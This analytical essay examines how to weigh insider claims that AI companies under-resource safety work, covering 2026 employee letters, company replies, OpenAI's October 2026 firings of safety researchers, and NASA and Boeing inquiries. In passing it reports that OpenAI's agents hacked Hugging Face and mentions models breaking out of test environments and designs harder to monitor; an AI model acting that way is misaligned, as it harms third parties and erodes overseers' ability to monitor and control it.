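Employees organised several campaigns in 2026, mostly about how governments and companies should control AI. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter against loosening limits on military uses of AI (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The letter was about how customers may use the models rather than safety teams' resources.

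OpenAI employees also campaigned inside the company. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees said they had also helped push the company towards supporting regulation, and it recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. These campaigns show that staff can change company policy, but Curi doesn't report employees demanding more safety staff or chips.

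The campaigns also differ in how much their signers risk. Curi notes that the most sought-after researchers have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and enormous leverage over their employers. Those researchers can sign almost anything, but a junior colleague on a work visa may have to be careful.

The largest campaign was "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy expert who had talked to many signers as saying "they don't want a pause".

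Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it.

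A company is unlikely to help write a letter accusing it of starving its safety teams. If a letter it helped write doesn't make that accusation, this is no evidence that the signers thought their teams had enough resources.

Signing a letter is also much safer when the chief executive has signed it than when the company opposes it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers (24 percent) stayed anonymous, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*.

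The organisers attracted so many signatories partly because they kept the text broad. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised them for asking only for preparation, avoiding words like "pause" and not spelling out the full danger. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about AI, objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer either to models that break out of test environments or to machines that replace humanity. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought that was the right choice.

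People with very different views could therefore sign the same sentence. Seventy signers added comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace wasn't yet dangerous, while a colleague, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, called what the industry was doing "insane and suicidal". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good without proper care.

A few comments did touch on safety resources. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". His job makes this useful testimony about time pressure, though more staff might not have relieved it. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that it "feels like" competition makes all the companies minimise their work on catastrophic risks. This comes closer to alleging that safety teams are starved, but it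 is his impression of a whole industry, and his job title doesn't suggest that he handles safety budgets.

Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted the industry to redirect more of its capabilities towards safety research but didn't say how much. The only staffing figure came from Mathieu Lariviere of Meta, who wrote that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work full-time on reducing AI risks. Nobody gave a figure for their own company's safety staff or compute.

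### Why a low share is weak evidence of disagreement

Andrew Trask calculated the shares for the pacing letter on the day it was released, using employee numbers from LinkedIn, and thezvi quotes them. The other shares in this table are rougher, except the one from 2023.

| Letter and group | Signers | Possible signers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's return, OpenAI | 747 | 770 | 97% |
| Right to Warn, current OpenAI employees | 4 | 770 to 1,700 | 0.2% to 0.5% |
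| Right to Warn, former OpenAI employees | 7 | Over 500 | About 1% |
| We Will Not Be Divided, OpenAI and Google | Hundreds | About 20,700 | Under 5% |
| Pacing the Frontier, Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| Pacing the Frontier, OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Pacing the Frontier, Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

For the Right to Warn letter, the range for current employees runs from OpenAI's headcount in November 2023 to that in October 2024. The total for former employees is the forum estimate of how many people might have signed OpenAI's exit agreement. For the military letter, the total is Trask's later count of staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

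The Google figure for the pacing letter is probably too high for DeepMind, because the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. Signatures also kept arriving, and Willison recorded 1,324 in all by early August. Korbak, Wang and Balesni counted 394 from OpenAI, or 3.8 percent of Trask's total, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote after the company fired them.

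The other 96 percent of OpenAI's staff didn't necessarily disagree. Before someone signs, they have to hear about the letter, agree with it and think that signing is worth the trouble and risk. If 60 percent of a company's employees agree with a letter, 40 percent hear about it in time, and 15 percent of those who agree and hear about it sign, then 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.15, or 3.6 percent, of employees sign. The share is the same if only 20 percent agree but 45 percent of those who agree and hear about it sign. We can't tell from the number of signatures alone whether most employees support the letter.

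For the same reason, Anthropic's share doesn't show that its employees were three times as worried as OpenAI's. Anthropic's employees may have heard about the letter sooner, or found it easier to sign after Amodei did. We don't know how many people the organisers of the Right to Warn letter approached, so we can't tell whether its 13 signers were a large or small share of them.

Whether someone signed a letter can reveal little about their views. In 2024, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the spirit of the Right to Warn letter sensible, but thought it "obviously crazy" to let safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgement. In 2026 he signed the pacing letter, but wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take. A count of signatures would leave out both his partial agreement with the first letter and his doubts about the second.

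A very high share can also mislead. When 97 percent of a company has signed a public letter, anyone can work out who hasn't, so refusing takes more courage than signing.

For a claim about safety resources, what matters is the share of people in a position to know who signed it. Suppose 12 members of a 25-person safety team sign a statement that their company has refused nine of their 14 requests for chips since January. Their statement, signed by 48 percent of the team, would be far better evidence of a shortage than the 1,324 signatures on the pacing letter. But if the company has 10,000 employees, a spokesperson could truthfully reply that 99.9 percent of them hadn't signed it.

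## Read the company's reply

When an insider says that a company starves its safety team of resources, the company is best placed to check, because it can look up the budget, the chip logs and the emails. It also has a strong interest in the outcome, so its reply needs the same scrutiny as an employee's complaint, starting with what it asserts and whether that contradicts what the employee said.

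Suppose an employee says that the company refused its safety team 500 chips in March. The company could answer in at least eight ways.

| Type of reply | What the company might say | What is left of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | "We don't discuss internal allocations." | All of it |
| Flat denial | "That's false. The team got all 500 chips." | Nothing, if the records support the denial |
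| Denial of a nearby claim | "We have never stopped any safety research." | All of it, because the employee didn't say the research stopped |
| A larger total | "We spend $1 billion a year on safety." | All of it, because the total may have gone to other teams |
| "Safety is everyone's job" | "Every engineer here works on safety." | All of it, but it becomes harder to check |
| Partial concession | "March was tight for every team." | Most of it, with an explanation to test |
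| Praise for the leaver | "We're grateful for her work." | All of it |
| Criticism of the accuser | "She left after a poor review." | All of it, though readers may want a second witness |

Real replies usually combine several of these. Facebook has already used the larger total, answering complaints about particular teams by citing its 40,000 safety and security staff.

### What Altman and Brockman told Leike

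When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained about compute. He also wrote that the company was long overdue in getting "incredibly serious" about the implications of AGI (Fortune, 2024).

Sam Altman replied on X the same day. He praised Leike's contributions to alignment research and safety culture, and wrote that "he's right we have a lot more to do". The next day Greg Brockman posted a longer reply signed by him and Altman. They thanked Leike and said OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called for international governance, and helped develop ways to test models for catastrophic dangers. They added that the future would be harder than the past, and that it was fine if meeting their safety standards delayed releases.

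Altman's sentence is a partial concession, but it isn't clear what he conceded. A company can have a lot more to do because it starves its safety team, or because the problem is very hard even with a generous safety budget. Neither post mentioned compute, the 20 percent pledge or the team's requests for chips. The two men answered the charge that OpenAI wasn't serious about AGI, but not the charge about resources. Readers could easily miss this because the second post was so long.

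Leaving something out of two hurried posts proves little. But Jeremy Kahn asked OpenAI about compute that same week and got no response. When Jason Kwon finally addressed the pledge in July, he reinterpreted it.

OpenAI credited Leike with building its safety culture, so it could hardly argue that he didn't know how its safety work was going.

### Two reports of rushed testing

OpenAI had released its GPT-4o model five days before Brockman's post. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the model's tests to meet the launch date. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" on its safety process, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

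She denied a related claim, but the employees had mainly complained about time. A team can run every test on its list and still have too little time to do them well. A member of the Preparedness team, whom OpenAI's critics had not chosen, told the Post that the tests took a single week, which was enough to complete them, but that the schedule was "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. Readers then no longer had to rely on the anonymous critics to know that the tests took a week, though people still disagreed about whether that was enough.

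In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with the tests, that OpenAI now gave staff and outside testers days to examine its most powerful models, rather than months as before. GPT-4's testers had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

This is a much better reply than a denial, because the company accepted the fact and offered an explanation that others could check. If automated tests do in days what people used to do in months, OpenAI could publish how many tests it ran on each model and what they found. One reason for doubt is that a GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Faster versions of existing tests may also miss a problem nobody has yet thought to test for.

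Together, the two replies largely confirm that OpenAI shortened its testing. They don't show whether its testers also had too few staff or chips.

### Silence from xAI, then "everyone's job"

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, an early 2026 Washington Post article by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using the company's chatbot, Grok, to build cyberweapons. The reporters got the team's size from two people and compared it with the dozens of staff on similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals. Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment.

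xAI's silence is only weak evidence that the figure was right. The company also ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey, so it may just not answer questions. Silence means more from a company that usually replies. Still, the size of a team is easy to look up and not much of a trade secret, so a company with 30 people on its safety team could have corrected the story in one sentence.

Two former employees then made broader charges to Field (2026), in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*. One said the company had let the safety team go and that "safety is a dead org at xAI". The other said engineers released changes straight to the public and that for a long time no human reviewed them. Field also noticed that the new organisation chart Musk posted showed no safety team. Musk attributed some recent departures to a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution", according to The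 Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety". According to the summary of his reply in MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), he said Tesla and SpaceX make the safest cars and rockets in the world, though neither has a massive, independent safety department. He called separate safety departments "fake" and said they exist to "assuage the concerns of outsiders".

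Musk didn't say xAI had a safety team of any size, so his reply comes close to confirming the complaint while denying that it matters. He also didn't answer the charge about unreviewed releases, as thezvi pointed out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

His argument has some merit. A safety department with no power to delay a release may do little except reassure people, and a former OpenAI employee made a similar complaint about safety roles at that company. But regulators can order a carmaker to recall cars or refuse a rocket company permission to launch, and failures in both industries are hard to hide. Regulators have much less power over AI companies, whose failures are also much easier to hide. The closest thing Grok has to a crash record is an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate that it generated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about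 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The reply also gives outsiders nothing to count. A company of 1,000 people that says everyone works on safety can claim 1,000 safety staff or none. A reporter would do better to ask who at xAI can stop a release and when someone last did.

xAI's recruitment is more informative than Musk's post. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that after the scandal over Grok's images, the company pushed to hire more people for its AI safety team and advertised new safety jobs. Someone there had evidently decided that the existing staff weren't enough.

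### When the reply is about the accuser

In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Outsiders can't tell who is right, but they can still judge her objection to the product on its merits. Attacks on an accuser's character matter more when a claim rests on their word alone, as many claims that a safety team was refused chips do.

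OpenAI has also accused safety researchers of leaking. In 2024 it reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov. Silicon UK noted that it wasn't clear what they were supposed to have leaked. The same uncertainty surrounds a larger dispute that began in the autumn of 2026.

### The October 2026 firings

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*).

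Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of how its agents hacked Hugging Face. The company had let outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research examine internal records, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. He wrote on X that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was his job. He wrote that nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and that nobody put anything in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

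Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which mostly means people can follow what a model is doing by reading its written reasoning. He wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any. He said that board members and top executives knew about his work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

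Wang, a programme manager, said OpenAI's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

On 8 October Korbak and two colleagues published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story to The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor, and said the story had undermined their own work. They had also heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, an allegation OpenAI had never raised with them. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for how employees may work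 with outside safety organisations.

In the letter, the fired employees complained mainly that the firings had frightened their former colleagues. They made the stronger charge, that OpenAI was punishing them for their safety work, in separate posts. Balesni called the firings "pretextual", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", and that the breach of trust went "beyond what's outlined in the letter" (The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026)). It told NPR that the three researchers had broken policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three,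 agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

OpenAI did not say what information the three fired researchers had mishandled. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, adds that the company didn't directly answer questions about which policies they had broken, the circumstances of the dismissals, or how it protects employees who raise safety concerns. In the Associated Press report carried by ABC News as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company explained only that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

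The memo's flat denial may not contradict Korbak and Balesni as much as it seems to. OpenAI may have fired them for what they told outside evaluators and sincerely regarded that as a security matter, while they may sincerely regard the same conversations as safety work. The two sides do disagree about the rules, which OpenAI calls clear. The three wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". A dated copy of the rules would help settle this without revealing private information about anyone.

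OpenAI also discusses the three together, although each describes a different accusation, so it could be right about one and wrong about another. A log of requests to the IT department would test part of Wang's account. Korbak's messages to METR would test his, but METR declined to comment on the firings.

The researchers' accounts are specific enough for OpenAI to contradict from its records, which is a mild reason to believe them. But the researchers chose what to include, and people fired for good reason could have written much the same letter. All three had posted on X in September about safety or slowing down AI development, which might suggest that OpenAI had a motive to retaliate. However, hundreds of their colleagues had signed the pacing letter and apparently kept their jobs. Until somebody outside OpenAI sees the findings of its investigation, readers can't decide between the researchers'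 account and the company's.

This dispute concerns retaliation and outside auditors more than resources. The three didn't ask for more safety staff or chips. The closest claim about resources came from OpenAI, which said it continues to invest significant resources in keeping models monitorable but gave no figure. The firings do make later testimony harder to interpret. If OpenAI's safety staff complain less about resources after October 2026, they may be better supplied, or they may be afraid of being fired like their colleagues.

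### What companies can't say, and where they may be right

A company can have good reasons to say little in reply. An employer that publishes an employee's alleged misconduct risks a lawsuit, and describing leaked information can spread it further. When a case is already in court, lawyers usually advise saying as little as possible. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, an engineer, is suing xAI, alleging that it fired him in September 2025, before a planned presentation to its leaders about safety. xAI would probably say little about his case whether or not his claim is true.

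These reasons justify withholding some answers better than others. Privacy is a good reason not to tell the public why OpenAI fired Korbak, but a poor reason not to tell Korbak. Nor does it prevent a company from saying how many people work on a safety team.

A company may also be right about a reorganisation. After OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, it said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team might have been a mistake, partly because doing so can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Safety researchers who sit with the people building a model may hear about its problems sooner and be able to use the same chips without a separate request.

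The Information also gave reasons for doubt. The new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman, who sat on the new Safety and Security Committee with three other directors. A merger also makes safety work harder for outsiders to judge, because a separate team has its own budget and a leader who can complain when that budget is too small. Once the team's members are spread across the company, even managers who have increased the work will find it harder to prove. They could still track how many hours people spend on the old team's problems and who argues for that work when the company allocates chips.

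Finally, the person who resigned may have lost a fair argument. Suppose ten teams each ask for 300 chips and the company has 1,000 to spare. If each team gets 100, the safety team has been treated like the others, but its leader may still resign, sincerely believing that safety deserved all 300. An executive who then says "we disagreed about priorities" is being accurate. That answer is weaker if the company had publicly promised a specific amount for the team's work, as OpenAI had before Leike resigned. OpenAI's leaders were free to change their priorities, but they owed the public an explanation of what happened to the promise.

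### What a strong rebuttal would contain

A company that has funded its safety work well could answer a complaint in a short paragraph. Here is an invented example:

"From 1 January to 30 June our alignment group, which has 40 full-time researchers, used 4 percent of the chip-hours on our research clusters. That figure excludes product monitoring and training on human ratings. An outside auditor with access to the cluster logs has checked it."

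Critics can try to disprove a specific figure. The definition stops the company from raising the share later by relabelling other work as safety. The period matters because a high share in spring doesn't answer a complaint about the previous winter. The auditor matters because everything else in the reply comes from the company. The auditor would need to be free to choose which logs to inspect and to publish any disagreement.

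Anthropic's 6 percent estimate rests on rough labels and a single week of data. OpenAI may be closer to having an outside checker. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and in October the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would soon publish details. Those contracts could let the assessors see how many chips each safety team asks for and receives, or limit them to testing models.

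## Compare cases that official inquiries settled: NASA and Boeing

No outsider has published a comparison of what an AI company's safety teams asked for and what they got. Investigators came much closer to making such a comparison at NASA and Boeing, after four accidents that killed all 360 people on board. They could choose which records to request and whom to question, whereas the reporters covering Facebook's papers mostly saw what one employee had copied. The investigators' reports help to separate two questions that are easy to confuse, whether there was a shortage and whether it did any harm.

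### Challenger and the missing safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a joint of a booster rocket. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, was surprised that after many hours of testimony no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited the safety staff to the teleconference the day before the launch, when NASA and the booster's manufacturer discussed it.

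NASA had few safety staff. Its chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth, together about a third of one job. At the Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, the quality staff shrank while the number of flights grew. NASA had declared the Shuttle operational in 1982, and the commission thought the agency had expected routine flights to need less checking.

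The commission also described how the shortage could have contributed to the accident. On the first nine flights, NASA found only one O-ring problem in the type of joint that later failed. More than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, had one. Nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality, said that if his people had assembled the figures properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you". The commission concluded that the staff cuts had "adversely affected mission safety" and that a properly working safety programme might have prevented the accident.

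This is the strongest official finding in any of these cases that a shortage of safety staff did harm, but the shortage wasn't the only fault. Marshall's quality office reported to the director whose hardware it checked, and a 1983 rule change had stopped many problem reports from reaching senior managers. One person could have spotted a pattern in 25 flights, so a larger staff with the same habits might have missed it too. The commission cited an interview with Bunn as evidence of the cuts at Marshall and gave no headcount from before or after them, so even an official finding may depend on an insider's word.

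The commission's finding also did not test an earlier complaint about staffing. Engineers had warned about the seal before the accident, but the evidence on staffing came from interviews afterward. Challenger therefore shows that a staff shortage can contribute to a disaster, but not that employees who complain of one are usually right.

NASA responded by creating a headquarters safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. This appeared to meet the commission's request, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the office never got direct authority over safety work at the space centres. Safety staff there still relied on funding from the programmes they were checking.

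### Columbia, José García and the safety panel

Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. This time the investigators had earlier warnings about staff and money to check.

Over the previous decade, the Shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, partly because NASA repeatedly moved money to the International Space Station. The programme's workforce, including contractors, fell 42 percent, from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and the number of NASA's own employees on the programme fell 55 percent.

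In 1994 Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator, told an audience that whenever he asked for budget cuts, people said the cuts would affect Shuttle safety. He said, "I think that's a bunch of crap". In March 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system". The committee recommended that NASA greatly reduce its oversight and said that this would not affect safety.

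The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, disagreed. In May 1995 it wrote that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". In August, José García, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Bill Clinton that the biggest threat to Shuttle crews since Challenger was under way at NASA.

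García's complaint was fairly specific. At Kennedy, a NASA engineering team and a contractor team checked each other's work, and NASA planned to end this double check to save money. García accepted that earlier cuts of about 30 percent at Kennedy had not significantly endangered the Shuttle, and this concession makes the letter more credible.

NASA went ahead, and in November 1995 it awarded most of the Shuttle's operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance. A year later the safety panel, which had itself warned of danger in 1995, reviewed the change and concluded that it had not created unacceptable risks. Anyone judging García's letter at the end of 1996 could have cited that conclusion as evidence that García was wrong.

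The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the panel's good marks "proved temporary". After several close calls in 1999, NASA appointed a team to examine the Shuttle's maintenance. The team reported in March 2000 that cuts in resources and staff were eroding the procedures that kept the Shuttle safe, and that some technical areas were "one-deep". By then NASA had accepted that the cuts had gone too far. It stopped them early and announced that it would hire several hundred people.

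The Columbia Accident Investigation Board confirmed much of what García had feared about the checks. It reported that NASA had cut its mandatory inspections at Kennedy by more than 80 percent, and nearly everyone interviewed there called the inspection process inadequate. Staff had asked for one more check of the main engines before installation, but NASA repeatedly refused over at least two years because it had too few people.

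The board didn't believe Kennedy's official figures, which looked excellent. Of 141,127 inspections in which an inspector could have rejected the work, only 20 ended in a rejection, or 0.014 percent. The board found that managers discouraged inspectors from rejecting the contractor's work and had them get faults fixed without recording them.

But the board also described these weaknesses as "unrelated to the Columbia accident". A team of 445 people reviewed about 16,500 maintenance documents, and only one of the problems they listed might have been connected to the accident. García was right that NASA was removing checks and making the work less reliable, but the missing checks didn't cause the loss of Columbia.

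The board was more cautious about money in general. It found "no straightforward answer" to whether tight budgets had threatened safe operation. A 1994 analysis had called the first cuts a "healthy tightening up". The board judged that by 2003 the programme was "operating too close to too many margins", and it listed years of resource constraints among the accident's organisational causes, along with schedule pressure, poor communication and overconfidence. It didn't estimate how much each had contributed.

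### Ed Pierson and the 737 factory

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. Boeing had built both at its factory in Renton, Washington, where Ed Pierson was a senior manager until August 2018.

On 9 June 2018 Pierson emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 programme, to say that the workforce was exhausted, that schedule pressure was leading people to skip established procedures, and that 38 unfinished aircraft were standing outside the factory. He asked Boeing to stop the production line until workers caught up. Pierson (2019), in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, told Congress that the factory had too few skilled mechanics, electricians and technicians, that planned overtime had more than doubled, and that quality problems had risen by over 30 percent.

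Campbell replied the next morning that quality came first and schedule second, and that Boeing was trying to make sure people took time off. Pierson says that when they met in July, he told Campbell the military would stop work over less, and Campbell answered that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. Boeing didn't stop the production line. In February 2019, after the first crash, one of its lawyers told Pierson that the company had seen nothing in its data to suggest hidden quality or safety problems.

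The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) largely supports Pierson's description of the factory. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after obtaining an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, its regulator and others. They printed Pierson's emails and Campbell's replies, so readers don't have to rely on Pierson's memory of that exchange. They also cited newspaper reports from September 2018 that the factory was about 31,000 jobs behind schedule and that Boeing had brought back about 600 retired employees, so Boeing evidently also thought it was short of people.

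The committee's staff blamed the crashes mainly on the aircraft's design and on poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers. Boeing had installed software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and it had made false assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. Pierson had no part in the design and hadn't known about these flaws.

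Pierson suspected that factory mistakes had caused the sensors to fail. His own testimony weakens this theory for the first crash. It mentions that mechanics had removed a defective sensor from that aircraft shortly before its last flight, so the sensor that misled MCAS was a replacement, not the one fitted at Renton. Faulty wiring could still have affected both sensors, and Pierson had reported many wiring problems. In August 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, told him that his concerns fell outside its role in the two investigations, so it neither tested nor rejected his theory.

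A Boeing engineer alleged that managers had refused to add synthetic airspeed, a backup way of calculating how fast the aircraft is flying, because of its cost and the pilot training it might require. The former head of the MAX programme said he hadn't known of any such proposal until he read about it in the news. But emails from 2013 show that employees had discussed it and worried about the training, and the committee's staff accepted that managers had turned it down. The committee's staff thought the system might have given the Indonesian flight's pilots another clue that a sensor had failed, but noted that the Ethiopian crew had diagnosed the fault correctly and still crashed.

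### The plan to cut quality inspectors

Boeing had just over 3,000 quality inspectors around Seattle at the start of 2019, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Boeing's overhaul of quality controls hits inspector jobs*. It planned to cut about 450 of these jobs that year and perhaps as many again in 2020, up to 30 percent in total. The company wanted to make tasks easier to do right the first time and to rely more on smart tools and sampling.

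Boeing quality inspectors objected that job cuts would put safety at risk to save money. They pointed to an internal audit, which Gates describes in *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts*. Boeing had checked 1,200 of 60,000 electrical grounding jobs from late 2018 and found that workers had done 93 percent of those 1,200 correctly, below its own standard of 95 percent. If the sample was representative, about 4,200 of the 60,000 jobs were defective.

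A spokesman said the audit system had "worked as designed" because it caught the problem. That is partly fair, since Boeing had to bring back full inspection of those jobs until ten aircraft in a row met the standard. But the problem also shows that Boeing had relaxed inspection of at least one process that wasn't ready.

Boeing also had a chart showing 20 percent fewer defects per aircraft in 2018 than in 2017. The Bend Bulletin's *Boeing overhauls quality controls* reported that several inspectors said managers had pressed them to have defects fixed without writing them up. The union's newspaper accused the company of "essentially masking defects", according to The Herald's *Boeing revamps quality control*. The Columbia investigators had confirmed almost exactly the same practice at Kennedy, but that doesn't prove it happened at Boeing. To find out, someone would need to compare the inspectors'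 records with the repairs mechanics made.

Boeing said it would move the inspectors to other work, such as preventing defects. The FAA was still reviewing the plan that spring, according to The Hill's *Despite 737 scrutiny, Boeing pushing ahead with plan to replace inspectors*.

### Barnett, Salehpour and the missing bolts

John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina until 2017, alleged that workers under pressure had lost track of defective parts and fitted some of them to aircraft. The FAA found in 2017 that at least 53 such parts were missing and ordered Boeing to act. Boeing said it had fixed the way it tracked parts. The FAA's finding confirmed Barnett's claim that parts were missing, but not his claim that workers had installed some of them.

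Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that the company had taken shortcuts when joining sections of the 787's body, leaving gaps that could weaken the aircraft over decades. Boeing called this inaccurate and said extensive testing had found no such fatigue. The FAA was still investigating when he testified. Both men mainly alleged that Boeing broke its own procedures to save time, so their cases are only indirect evidence about staffing.

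The clearest official link between Boeing's factory work and an accident came after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Renton had removed the panel for a repair and refitted it without its four bolts, and that nobody had recorded the removal. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory staff. Pierson had feared this kind of mistake in the same factory, but it happened five years after his warning and can't show what went wrong in 2018.

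### How the claims stand

| Claim and date | Reply | What investigators found | Was harm shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA had too few safety staff before Challenger (raised by the commission, 1986) | NASA created a new safety office | Confirmed | Yes, as one of several causes |
| Calling the Shuttle mature is complacent (safety panel, May 1995) | NASA followed the Kraft committee's advice | Confirmed: the board said the Shuttle was never mature | Yes, as one of several causes |
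| Removing double checks endangers crews (García, August 1995) | NASA went ahead | Confirmed that inspections fell sharply and were inadequate | No: unrelated to the Columbia accident |
| Giving one contractor most of the work is unsafe (some members of Congress, 1995) | NASA made safety a condition of performance fees | Mostly rejected: no evidence that this alone added technical risk, though communication suffered | No |
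| The 737 factory is exhausted and rushed (Pierson, June 2018) | Quality comes first; no hidden problems in the data | Largely supported | No: the NTSB declined to examine it |
| Managers refused a backup airspeed system over cost (Boeing engineer, 2019) | The programme's former head hadn't heard of it | Supported | Possible, but not shown |
| Cutting inspectors puts safety at risk (inspectors, early 2019) | Cuts only where few defects occur | Open: one audit fell short | No |
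| Workers lost and fitted defective 787 parts (Barnett, from 2017) | Boeing said it had fixed its tracking | Partly confirmed: 53 parts missing | No |
| Gaps in the 787's body could weaken it (Salehpour, April 2024) | Inaccurate; tests found no fatigue | Open when he testified | No |

The investigators confirmed shortages or missing checks much more often than they could link them to an accident. An insider may therefore correctly report a staff shortage but still be wrong about what it will cause.

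### Why these cases make warnings look too good

Official inquiries follow disasters, so they examine warnings only from organisations where something went badly wrong. This makes warnings in general look more accurate than they are.

Suppose staff complain of dangerous shortages at 300 organisations, and are right at 100 of them. Over the next ten years, 5 percent of the organisations with real shortages have a disaster, and so do 1 percent of the others. That gives five disasters where the staff were right and two where they were wrong. Anyone who reads only the inquiries into those seven disasters will conclude that such complaints are right 71 percent of the time, when the true figure is 33 percent.

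Investigators also know the outcome when they read earlier warnings. The Columbia board reviewed more than 50 earlier reports on NASA and the Shuttle, so it was likely to find some passages that looked prophetic. This is a reason to give more weight to warnings that named a particular check or team in advance, as García's did, than to general unease.

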